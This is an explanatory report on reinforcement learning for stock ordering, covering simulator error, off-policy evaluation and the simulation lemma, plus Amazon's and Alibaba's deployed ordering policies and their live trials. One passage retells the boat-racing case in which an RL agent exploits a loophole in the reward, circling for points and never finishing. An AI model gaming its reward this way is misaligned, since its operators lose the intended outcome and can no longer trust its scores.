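# Reinforcement learning in live markets and supply chains: safety, scale and robustness

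## How reinforcement learning works, and why a good simulator score is not enough

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward over time. Nobody labels the right decisions in advance. RL became famous when RL programs beat human champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. Companies have since applied it to ordering stock, dispatching drivers, bidding for advertising space and trading shares.

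A reinforcement learning program can practise on a real game but not on a real supply chain or stock exchange, so developers usually train it in a simulator, a program that stands in for the market or supply chain, or on records of past decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports gains of tens of percent to more than a hundred percent in simulations and tests on past data, but only a fraction of a percent to a few percent in live operation. Part of the difference arises because a live program has to outperform the system already in use, which is often good. Simulated scores also mislead for other reasons, which a small example can show.

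### A shop that reorders once a week

Suppose a shop reorders one product every Monday. The **state** is what the shop knows when it decides: units on the shelf, units on order and recent weekly sales. The **action** is the number of units it orders. The **reward** is the week's revenue minus the week's costs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and Baisa, 2026) gives prices for a simulated shop of this kind. Each unit sells for £2.00 and costs £0.40 to order, plus £0.20 per order. Each unit left over costs £0.30 to hold, and each unit a customer wanted but could not buy carries a £1.00 penalty. The paper's shop orders daily, but the same prices work for a weekly one. Suppose the shop has 10 units on Monday, orders 15 that arrive at once, and 20 customers each want one unit. It sells 20 units for £40.00, pays £6.20 for the order and pays £1.50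 to hold the five left over, so the reward is £32.30. If it had ordered only five, it would have sold 15 units for £30.00, paid £2.20 for the order and incurred £5.00 in penalties, for a reward of £22.80.

The action also changes the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) writes this as a formula, here with $x_t$ for the stock, $a_t$ for the order, $d_t$ for demand and $m$ for the storage limit:

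$$x_{t+1} = \max\big(\min(x_t + a_t,\, m) - d_t,\; 0\big)$$

This rule and the odds of each level of demand make up the *dynamics* of the problem. RL theory assumes that the state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. If the shop's records omit 15 units already on a lorry, the shop will order them twice.

A **policy** is the rule that maps the state to an action. Retailers used policies long before RL. Under the classic $(s,S)$ rule, a shop waits until stock on hand and on order falls to $s$ or below, then orders enough to bring it back up to $S$. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that a rule of this form is optimal when each order carries a fixed cost and the pattern of demand stays the same. An RL policy is typically a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, compared with two in the $(s,S)$ rule.

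The **value** of a state is the total reward the shop can expect from there on under a given policy, with later weeks counting for less. The **discount factor**, $\gamma$, sets how much less:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a pound next week counts as 95p and a pound the week after as about 90p. If no week's reward can exceed 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so this discount factor means looking roughly 20 weeks ahead. Training aims to maximise value rather than immediate reward, so a large order that lowers this week's reward may still be right because the stock will sell in a month.

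### Ways to train and test a policy

To improve, a program has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that looks worse than another to find out what it does. A shop that has always ordered 15 units has no record of what follows an order of 40. Exploring in a simulator loses no real money, and a developer can do as much of it as computing time allows. Haines and Baisa trained each network for five million simulated days, about 13,700 years of trading. A real shop that decides weekly makes 52 decisions a year and loses money on every bad one.

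**Offline RL** learns a policy from logged decisions without trying new ones in the live system. The usual problem, as the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, is that the learned policy may reach combinations of state and action that the log barely covers. Training can then assign high values to orders that nobody ever placed, because the log has no outcomes for those orders that could correct the estimates.

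A **backtest** runs a finished policy over past data and calculates what it would have earned. This is safe because it takes no real decisions, but the data reflects someone else's decisions. If the shop sold out at 12 units last March, the record shows 12 sales, however many customers left with nothing. *Off-policy evaluation* is the statistical version of a backtest, and estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy generated. One common method gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would also have been likely to take. The more the two policies differ, the fewer logged actions carry any weight, and the noisier the estimate gets.

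An **A/B test** is a live experiment in which a retail chain randomly assigns each shop to the new policy or the old one and compares the results. This gives much better evidence than a simulator score, since real customers and suppliers respond to real orders. The results can still mislead if the two groups share a resource. For example, if both draw on one warehouse, heavy ordering by one group leaves less stock for the other, which makes the heavy-ordering policy look better than it is. A *switchback test* avoids this by alternating the whole system between the two policies from one time period to the next.

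### How a simulated score misleads

Every simulator gets some of the dynamics wrong, and RL is unusually good at exploiting those errors. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether the gain comes from a real opportunity or a mistake in the simulator. For example, if simulated suppliers always deliver in full and on time, a policy that keeps very little stock will score well, but it will run out in practice when deliveries are late or incomplete. The inventory benchmark *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) guards against one version of this problem by recording what a policy requested separately from what suppliers shipped, so that the policy never counts goods that were not shipped.

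Average accuracy is a poor test of a simulator for the same reason. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose building simulators through a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. In their experiments on small control problems, which are much simpler than a supply chain, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

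A simulator can also become inaccurate when conditions change after it is built. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing RL under such shifts, sorts them by where they occur. For the shop, examples would be a new supplier with slower lorries (dynamics), theft that makes the stock count wrong (observation), a wholesaler that rounds orders up to full cases (action), a rise in storeroom rent (reward), and sales figures that arrive a day late (latency).

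Haines and Baisa studied a milder form of this problem. Demand in their simulation switches between a quiet regime averaging 5 units a day and a busy one averaging 25, and the policy is never told which regime is active. When orders arrived immediately, the best $(s,S)$ rule earned 1,625 reward points per run and a neural network with memory earned 1,738. With a ten-day wait for deliveries, the rule lost 201 points and the network still earned 329. The network had a large advantage because it could infer a change in regime from recent sales, although a cap on order size also hampered the $(s,S)$ rule more than the networks. But the network was tested on the same two regimes it had trained on, with the same odds of switching, and not on an unfamiliar third regime, which would have been harder.

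Training a policy to withstand changed conditions can reduce its performance when conditions stay the same. In an inventory example from *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an ordinary policy earned more than policies trained for robustness as long as demand stayed close to the training pattern. As demand moved further from that pattern, the ordinary policy's earnings fell rapidly and the robust policies earned more. A developer who compares the policies only in the training simulator will therefore choose the ordinary one.

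The reward may leave out something that matters. At a six-day delivery time, Haines and Baisa's highest-scoring policy met 84% of demand, the lowest share of the three policies. It held 27 units on average, while the $(s,S)$ rule held 56. That was the right trade given the prices in the reward. But an owner who believes that customers stop coming after finding the shelf empty twice would disagree, and would have to change the £1.00 penalty to get a different policy.

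Back's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning* retells the best-known extreme case, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and its designers assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. The RL program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet the program scored about 20% above human players on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the shop, that means tracking empty shelves and waste as well as the reward.

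The hardest problem for any test on past data is that the world reacts to the policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list this as one of four sources of change after deployment, along with outside events, changing goals and new situations. In trading, the reaction is market impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause. In Barati and Hu's benchmark, it can be a change in customer goodwill, which affects later demand. Each period with empty shelves multiplies goodwill by 0.90 and each good period multiplies it by 1.01, so it takes eleven good periods to make up for one bad one. A simulator without this feedback counts the lost sale but misses the drop in later demand.

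Rawat measured how badly such feedback can distort an evaluation. In a simulated market, a firm offers each of 40 successive customers a discount of between zero and 25%. Customers compare their offer with the average of the discounts so far, so a large discount makes the normal price look worse to later customers. Never discounting was the best of six candidate policies. Rawat then ranked the six using only logged data. When the logged discounts had been chosen at random, a standard estimator's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, which is no better than guessing.

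The random log contained every possible discount many times over, but it lacked many of the situations that arise when one policy is followed for a long time. Random discounts average out somewhere in the middle, so customers in the log had almost never become used to full price, and 75% of the situations that the no-discount policy creates lay below the first percentile of what the log had reached. A log that mixed seven different past pricing policies raised the correlation to 0.70. In practice, somebody has to have tried each kind of policy for long enough to see where it leads, as well as trying every action.

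### The simulation lemma

For wrong dynamics, a theorem puts a ceiling on the damage. Let $V$ be a policy's real value and $\hat V$ its value in the simulator. Let $\epsilon$ be the transition error: add up the absolute differences between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and take the worst case over all states and actions. If the rewards are right and never exceed $R_{\max}$, the *simulation lemma* holds for every policy:

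$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The two factors of $1-\gamma$ have separate origins. In a single step, the simulator puts up to $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the predicted return by at most the maximum total future reward, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by one step, so the error from that step is at most $\gamma \epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted errors divides by $1-\gamma$ again.

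With $\gamma = 0.95$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.95 \times 0.01 / 0.0025 = 3.8$, on a scale whose maximum is 20. So a simulator whose next-state probabilities are off by a total of one percentage point could misjudge a policy's value by almost a fifth of the scale. The bound is much looser for longer horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error gives a bound of 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

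The bound is loose, though. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from a version with an extra 2 in the denominator, which gives 1.9 in the example. They show that the usual proof still overcounts, because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. Their corrected bound is 1.74 in the example, and they construct a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly, so it can't be tightened without extra assumptions. They also note that the loss from deploying a policy can be twice the value error, or about 3.5 in the example, because the simulator's score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the one that should have been chosen.

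Typical errors can be far smaller than the worst-case bound. Rawat estimated the dynamics of a small machine-replacement problem from samples, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum value of 10. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average value error was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0, which is more than the maximum value. With 5,000 samples, the error was 0.036 and the bound was 1.02, and the estimated model led to the right policy in every run. The bound was about 28 times the error in both cases.

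That factor of 28 may not hold for a warehouse, because Rawat's problem has only two states and two actions, and its errors came from random sampling, with no large network to exploit them. The $\epsilon$ in the lemma is also a worst case that developers can rarely measure. A simulator fitted to years of 15-unit orders may be accurate at 15 units, but its error at 40 is unknown. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this with a second version of the lemma, which measures the model's error only on the data that developers have and adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Neither version helps if the reward omits something or the simulator does not represent customer goodwill.

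### Nine challenges, three requirements

By the late 2010s, RL had many successes in simulation but few real deployments. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) tried to explain why, and its nine challenges became a standard statement of the problem. This report adds the shop examples to that list.

1. Training offline from the fixed logs of another policy, such as the shop's old ordering rule.
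2. Learning on the real system from few samples, at 52 orders a year.
3. Large or continuous sets of states and actions, as when a chain orders thousands of products together.
4. Safety constraints that the policy should never, or at least rarely, break. A cold store holds only so much.
5. Partial observability and change over time: a rival opens across the road, and no database records it.
6. Reward functions that nobody has fully specified, or that mix several goals or attitudes to risk.
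7. Operators who want explanations, like the buyer who asks why 400 umbrellas have arrived.
8. Decisions at the speed of the system, which is easy for weekly orders and hard when a user is waiting for a web page.
9. Long or unknown delays in measurements, actions or rewards.

A year later, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) built all of these challenges except explainability into simulated robot tasks. Two of the strongest algorithms at the time failed quickly when they faced mild versions of several challenges at once. That result is now mostly of historical interest. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) found standard RL algorithms competitive with rule-based methods on a set of tasks modelled on real ones. The list of challenges has dated less, and *Reinforcement Learning in the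 Real World* (2026) still centres on two of its themes: too little data from exploration, and deployment conditions that change enough to force a redesign.

For judging a particular system, the nine challenges reduce to three requirements.

**Safety** means that losses and rule breaches stay bounded, both during learning and afterwards. The usual formal goal is the highest reward among policies whose accumulated cost on each constraint stays under a set limit. This is weaker than a *hard constraint*, which must hold at every step regardless of the reward for breaking it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each constraint separately, throughout training and use. They also note that breaches are rare in logs, so a policy trained on past data has very few examples of what it must avoid.

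**Scalability** means that a company can train, run and maintain one system across its whole operation. Millions of related actions are easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because experience with one product carries over to the next, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Research papers tend to skip maintenance. According to Behdin and colleagues, most deployed policies stay fixed after launch until performance drops and someone retrains them. A single shop can tolerate this, but a chain with thousands of products needs staff and monitoring systems to notice the drop.

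**Robustness** means that performance holds when conditions change. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure it by running the policy in a set of altered test environments and averaging the results. They also look at the worst result, since an average can hide a collapse in one environment. For the shop, the altered environments might double the delivery time, halve demand, or corrupt one stock count in ten. The test covers only the changes its designers thought of beforehand.

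## Amazon's stock ordering: a simulator that got deliveries wrong

Every week, an online retailer has to decide how many units of each product to buy from its suppliers. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy for this by replaying Amazon's records and changing only the orders, so it didn't need a model of demand. In a live trial, the policy reduced stock with no measurable change in revenue. But the simulator assumed that suppliers send every order complete and in one shipment. A second Amazon paper replaced that assumption with a learned model of deliveries, and the resulting policies earned more than the existing system in two further trials.

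### Turning records into a simulator

*Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chains*, a set of slides by Madeka, Foster and Kakade on the 2022 work, gives an example. A product costs $1 and sells for $2. The retailer has 100 units, sells 20 and orders 10 more, so the next period starts with 90. To test a policy that would have ordered 40, the simulator keeps the recorded demand of 20 and recalculates everything else. Spending rises from $10 to $40, and the next period starts with 120 units. Repeating this for each period gives the stock and profit that the new policy would have had.

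This works only if customers would have wanted the same 20 units whatever the retailer ordered. Madeka and colleagues treat four variables as *exogenous*, meaning that the policy's actions don't affect them: demand, selling price, purchase cost and *lead time* (the wait between an order and its delivery). They include the selling price because Amazon matches competitors' prices, so the price often changes for reasons unrelated to Amazon's stock.

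If the assumption holds, one set of records can test a huge number of policies. Let $N$ be the number of products, $T$ the number of weeks and $K$ the number of candidate policies. Let $J$ be a policy's true average reward per product and $\hat J$ its average in the replay. If the products' histories are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this bound holds for all $K$ policies at once:

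$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; T\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 80,000 products, a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the error per week is at most about 1% of the range between the lowest and highest possible weekly reward. With a billion policies, this limit rises to 1.2%. If orders did affect demand, the records might have to cover whole sequences of orders. Even with only two possible orders each week, there are 67 million sequences over 26 weeks.

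The bound is less reassuring for a real retailer. Christmas raises demand for thousands of products at once, so their histories are not independent. According to the slides, a few products also bring in most of the reward. These products widen the range so much that 1% of it may exceed the weekly profit on an ordinary product.

The records also omit demand for products that had sold out, which Madeka and colleagues estimate from page views. Suppose 600 people view a product while it is in stock and 30 buy it, a conversion rate of 5%. If another 400 view it after it sells out, the method adds 20 units of missed demand, for a total of 50. The records also lack lead times for weeks without an order, so the simulator draws them from a forecast. Errors in these estimates add a term to the bound in proportion to their size, by an argument borrowed from the simulation lemma.

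### Where orders do affect the outside world

Ordering decisions can affect costs and demand, so the world is, in the slides' words, "not perfectly exogenous". A supplier may give a discount on a large order, so the purchase cost can depend on the policy. Some customers who find a product sold out will come back for it, which moves demand from one week to another. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% to 23% of customers were willing to wait, but according to the slides, this effect did not look significant in practice. Page views could also fail as a measure of missed demand if sold-out products appear lower in search results, where fewer people see them.

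A more serious problem appears when the policy also decides where to keep the stock. Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues explain in *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) that local stock affects the delivery date Amazon offers, and that customers are more likely to buy when delivery is faster. So moving stock closer to customers changes demand.

A new stock policy also changes which warehouse ships each order. In an example from Savorgnan and colleagues, the old policy keeps ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, so four orders from Los Angeles have to cross the country. A new policy would keep five in each city and ship the four locally at low cost. A model trained only on records of the first arrangement has no examples of the second. Savorgnan and colleagues propose replaying individual page views through Amazon's real delivery-promise and fulfilment systems, with the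 new stock levels filled in. That would provide test cases the records lack, but their preliminary results cover only conditions similar to the training data.

Products also compete for warehouse space, but a simulator that treats each product separately ignores this. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) adds a second network to keep total stock within limits. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) uses such a network to forecast a price for storage space, which the ordering policy then takes into account. In a backtest with 100 different sets of storage limits, this cut the average overshoot from 28.9% to 3.5% and reduced the reward by 0.3%. The price discourages overfilling but doesn't prevent it, and stock still exceeded the limit by more than 10% in 9.1% of weeks. The backtest's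 limits were stricter than a real retailer would normally face.

### DirectBackprop

Many RL methods treat the simulator as a black box. They vary the policy's actions at random, see which variations score better and adjust the policy accordingly. Madeka and colleagues had no need to guess in this way, because they knew the formulas for stock and reward inside their simulator. The total reward over a replayed history is therefore one long function of the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$. Their method, *DirectBackprop*, differentiates that function using the chain rule:

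$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac{\partial R_{i,t}}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the reward from product $i$ in week $t$. For a single order, the derivative is the value of ordering one extra unit. That unit costs $c$ now and stays in stock until the first week in which the product would otherwise have sold out. If that happens $k$ weeks later and the selling price is $p$, the extra unit is worth $-c + \gamma^k p$. With the prices from the slides, a discount factor of 0.99 and a sellout five weeks later, that is $-1 + 0.99^5 \times 2$, or about 90 cents. If the product never sells out, the unit brings in only its value as leftover stock. The full derivative also includes the effect on later orders, since the network usually orders less when there is more stock.

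In each round of training, the program picks a batch of products, runs the current policy through each product's history, adds up the discounted rewards, and moves $\theta$ slightly in the direction that increases the total. All products share one network, which outputs an order as a multiple of the product's recent average demand, so it can handle both a product that sells five units a week and one that sells 5,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) developed the same idea in parallel, under the name hindsight differentiable policy optimization.

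Madeka and colleagues trained on 104 weeks of data and tested on 19 later weeks. They compared each policy with an oracle given future demand, prices and lead times. DirectBackprop earned 79% of the oracle's reward, and the best conventional rule earned 74%. A *newsvendor* rule, which raises stock to a target that balances lost sales against unsold stock, earned 65%.

### The first live trial

In the live trial, the team randomly split 10,000 products into two groups for 26 weeks. DirectBackprop set the orders for one group, and the production system, a newsvendor rule, set them for the other. Stock in the DirectBackprop group was 12% lower, with a margin of error of six percentage points. The difference in revenue was not statistically significant.

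Holding an eighth less stock would be a substantial saving if sales stayed the same, but the result does not establish that they were exactly the same. When a few products account for most of the money, chance differences between the groups can hide a small loss or gain, and the slides describe real-world effects as "really hard to measure". Products in the two groups may also have affected each other by sharing warehouse space or being substitutes. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) compares fixed assignment of products with switchback tests for this kind of experiment, and calls the live evaluation of ordering policies "largely underexplored".

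Madeka and colleagues' simulator assumed that suppliers always fill orders completely. They warned that such a mismatch with reality could make a backtest's ranking of policies meaningless. For example, a policy that always buys more might do better in reality because it has spare stock when deliveries fall short. Their remedy was to keep checking the simulator against reality.

### Two models of a delivery

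*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delivery problem. Real orders often arrive in several shipments over several weeks. A supplier short of stock may send 75 units of an order for 100. The retailer's software may also round an order up to a full case or a supplier's minimum, so more arrives than the policy requested.

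The 2022 simulator used a *vendor lead time* (VLT) model. It draws one lead time, $v$, for each order, and the whole order arrives $v$ weeks later. Andaz and colleagues proposed a *quantity over time* (QOT) model. In this model, the supplier has at most $U$ units to send, and a fraction $\rho_j$ of the shipment arrives $j$ weeks after the order. If the retailer orders $a$ units, the number that arrives in week $j$ is:

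$$o_j = \min(U, a)\,\rho_j, \qquad \sum_j \rho_j = 1$$

Suppose a shop has 40 units, sells 20 a week and orders 100 at the start of week 1. Under the VLT model with a two-week lead time, all 100 units arrive after week 2. In reality, 40 arrive after week 2, another 40 after week 6, and the last 20 never come. In QOT terms, the supplier had $U = 80$ units and sent half in each shipment.

| Week | Stock at start, VLT simulator | Stock at start, reality | Sales lost in reality |
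|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

The simulator predicts seven weeks without a lost sale, but the shop actually loses 40 sales out of 140. If each sale brings in $2 and each unit costs $1, the simulated profit is $180 and the real one is $120, with 20 units left over. The simulator also never delivers part of an order, so a policy trained in it can't learn whether to wait for the other 60 units or order again when only 40 arrive after week 2.

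A retailer rarely knows how much a supplier could have sent, so Andaz and colleagues trained a neural network, *Gen-QOT*, to forecast arrivals directly. It generates a sequence of shipments much as a language model generates a sequence of words. Each item in the sequence gives the number of weeks since the last shipment and the fraction of the order that arrived, and a special marker ends the sequence. For example, an order for 10 units might bring three units in the second week, five in the third and four in the fifth. That makes 12 units, which can happen when the software rounds an order up.

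The team trained Gen-QOT on orders for 250,000 products and tested it on later orders. It forecast lead times no better than a simpler network, and 2% to 3% worse at the median and above. Unlike that network, it could also represent split shipments and missing units. Its forecasts of when an order would be complete were well calibrated. For example, events it gave a 20–30% chance happened 24% of the time.

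Using Gen-QOT with DirectBackprop required a shortcut. The simulator converts the sampled arrivals into fractions of the order, and the derivative treats those fractions as constant. In the shop example, the fraction is 80%, so the derivative counts the 101st unit ordered as 0.8 of a unit delivered, even though a supplier with only 80 units would send nothing extra. The next simulated run can correct for this, because Gen-QOT takes the larger order into account when it forecasts new arrivals.

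### What the better delivery model was worth

Andaz and colleagues then compared two DirectBackprop policies in a backtest that used Gen-QOT deliveries. The one trained with the VLT model earned 9.6% more than a newsvendor rule, and the one trained with Gen-QOT earned 17.8% more. The Gen-QOT policy had an advantage because the backtest used the simulator it had trained in. Still, this is the only direct comparison of the two, and it suggests that training with a wrong delivery model can eliminate almost half of the possible gain even when the rest of the simulator is the same.

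Their paper reports three live trials against the production system, a base-stock rule (one that orders up to a target level). Trial 1 is the 2022 trial with more measurements. Trials 2 and 3 tested Gen-QOT-trained policies for several months on thousands of products. The table shows changes relative to the production system, all significant at the 95% level.

| | Trial 1 (VLT) | Trial 2 (QOT) | Trial 3 (QOT) |
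|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not significant |
| Sales | not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The new estimate for stock in Trial 1, a 15.2% cut, is within the margin of error of the original 12%. The 31% rise in orders is more surprising, because a policy that received that many more units and sold the same number would end up with more stock. Unless the averages weight products differently, many of the extra units must not have arrived during the trial. That would fit a policy trained to expect complete deliveries, although the paper does not test this explanation.

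In Trial 2, the policy ordered fewer units but held 11% more stock and sold more. The extra stock may explain some of its gain, because the reward in the paper subtracts the cost of buying stock but has no separate cost for storing it. Trial 3 is better evidence on this point because the team chose a policy that backtests predicted would hold about as much stock as the existing system. Its stock rose by only 3.3%, and its reward still rose by 2.7%.

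The trials ran at different times, so the difference between Trial 1 and the other two can't be attributed to the delivery model alone. As usual, the live gains were well below the simulated ones. The Gen-QOT policy gained 17.8% in the backtest and 2.7% to 3.5% live, although the products, period and baseline differed. A 3% gain across a large retailer is still a lot of money. The slides call DirectBackprop "our current production policy", and *DeepStock* (Xie et al.) also describes Amazon as having adopted this type of training. All three trials, however, compared the learned policy with a base-stock rule.

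### Checking the simulator against the trials

A live trial can test the simulator as well as the policy. Andaz and colleagues used data from Trial 1 to estimate the policy's effect on stock in both the VLT and QOT simulators, then compared these estimates with the effect they had measured live. The measured effect fell within the QOT simulator's confidence interval, and they concluded that this simulator captures what happens to stock in the real supply chain. They limited that conclusion to stock levels. A simulator could predict stock levels correctly and still misjudge profit, for example by wrongly predicting which products run out.

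The second check used Trial 3 to examine the delivery forecasts. Gen-QOT was trained on orders placed by older systems, and a new policy might place orders that were rare in its training data. If so, its forecasts should have been worse for the products the new policy controlled, but they were not noticeably worse. For the total quantity received one to nine weeks after an order, calibration differed between the groups by at most 2.2%, and every confidence interval included zero. For arrival times, one of ten comparisons showed a significant difference, which could easily happen by chance.

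The same data also showed that Gen-QOT's forecasts had become less accurate. In the earlier test data, orders that it gave a 20–30% chance of being complete within three weeks met that deadline 25% of the time. During Trial 3, they did so 42% of the time in the control group and 41% in the group under the new policy. The error was about the same in both groups, so the new policy did not cause it, though without a control group the team could easily have blamed the policy. Deliveries had probably changed since the training period (distribution shift). The policy still beat the production system in that trial, so it worked despite some error in its delivery model, but a company that keeps using such a simulator has to retrain the forecasting model as suppliers change.

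### Teaching the policy known ordering rules

A policy can also fail when its stock reaches a level it never saw in training. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, tried to prevent this with results from classical inventory theory. In many ordering problems, theorists have proved that the best order, $q$, should fall as stock, $y$, rises, but by no more than one unit for each extra unit of stock:

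$$-1 \le \frac{\partial q}{\partial y} \le 0$$

During training, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy broke this rule or another known one. The penalty grows with the square of the violation. DirectBackprop already relies on automatic differentiation, so checking the slopes adds little computing time. The team decided against building the rule into the network's structure, which would have made it impossible to break, because such networks are less flexible or harder to train, and can't express all the known rules.

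To test the penalty, they used public sales data from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, with made-up prices and costs. They trained policies on 42 weeks of 2013 that excluded Christmas, then tested them on more than three years of later data, which included several Christmases and the spike in demand after the April 2016 earthquake. They repeated the training on 200 random sets of products, with and without the penalty.

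With 1,000 products in each training set, the median reward was about 2,200 with or without the penalty. The average stayed close to the median with the penalty, but without it a few policies failed catastrophically and pulled the average down to about −735,000. One of these policies responded to the earthquake by ordering heavily, which pushed its stock far above any level reached in training. At those levels its orders were essentially noise, and it kept buying as stock piled up. With 10,000 products in each training set, the two versions performed almost equally.

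A median score or a single training run would probably not have shown this failure. The penalty makes the failure less likely but can't rule it out, since training applies the penalty only to the stock levels the policy visits. Maggiar and colleagues tested the method on simulated demand and the Favorita data, and report no live trial.

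## Alibaba's stock ordering: one policy for a million product-warehouse pairs

Since October 2025, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has used one learned policy, a neural network, to set the orders for every product it owns and sells on its shopping site Tmall. The policy covers over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs, while Amazon's published trials covered thousands of products. Xie et al., a team from Alibaba and four universities, call the method DeepStock. They have strong evidence for its scale but weaker evidence than Amazon for its benefit, because no trial assigned products to the new policy at random.

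### From human buyers to one model per product group

Alibaba's algorithms used to recommend orders, which human buyers could ignore. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, describe a newer system in which the algorithm's order is final. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the team first tested it in April 2020 at a Shanghai branch of Alibaba's supermarket chain, Freshippo. From August 2020 to November 2021, the team ran a contest between algorithms and human buyers at Tmall.

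Chinese cities went in and out of lockdown during the contest, and human buyers responded by ordering more. Liu and colleagues saw this lead to the *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in customer demand cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Large orders can also cause stockouts when suppliers are short of stock. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of a doubled order, which might take 30% longer to arrive and come 20% less complete. Suppose an order for 100 units normally arrives in full after ten days. A buyer who orders 200 would get 160 after 13 days, and the shelf could be empty for the last three. Chicago Booth reports that products managed by human buyers had larger orders and sold out more often.

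The algorithms avoided some of this because they included a learned model of how suppliers respond to orders. The researchers estimated that, for goods with $10 million in daily sales, an algorithm that treated the retailer as the only decision-maker could add $19 million a year to profit, and one that also modelled the supplier could add $31 million. The algorithms did best on slow-selling products, while people still handled bestsellers and products with frequent promotions. By the end of the contest, algorithms were ordering more than half of Tmall's products.

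This early RL system was hard to extend because developers had to sort products into groups and train a separate model for each, with its own data processing, networks and tuning. The groups needed separate models because bestsellers must stay in stock, slow sellers must not sit in the warehouse for months, and suppliers differ in how often and how fast they deliver. Models trained on bestsellers also transferred poorly to slow sellers, which have little sales data of their own.

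According to Xie et al., this took a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. The conventional method forecasts demand and then calculates the best order, and a team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain it. Alibaba therefore kept much of its catalogue on that method.

### Ten days to try ten settings

Much of the work was tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings developers choose before training starts, such as how much each update changes the network. The two standard RL algorithms in the study each have at least ten that may need adjusting. With only three options for each of ten settings, there are 59,049 combinations. Testing one combination once takes about 24 hours at Alibaba, so testing them all in sequence would take about 160 years. The best combination also changes with the data, and two runs with identical settings can give different results because training is partly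 random.

One of the two algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a second network to estimate the future cost of placing a given order in a given state, then adjusts the policy towards orders with a lower estimated cost. The other, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tries random variations on the policy's orders and reinforces those that turn out well, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Amazon's DirectBackprop, which Xie et al. call a differentiable simulator, is much less sensitive to its settings than either algorithm.

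### A target level built from demand

Xie et al. changed the meaning of the network's output. In a standard RL program, the network outputs the order itself. In DeepStock, it outputs five coefficients, which the program uses to calculate a target stock level. The order is the target minus the stock the company already has or expects:

$$q = \max\big(c(I, x)\cdot f(x) - \mathrm{tot}(I),\; 0\big)$$

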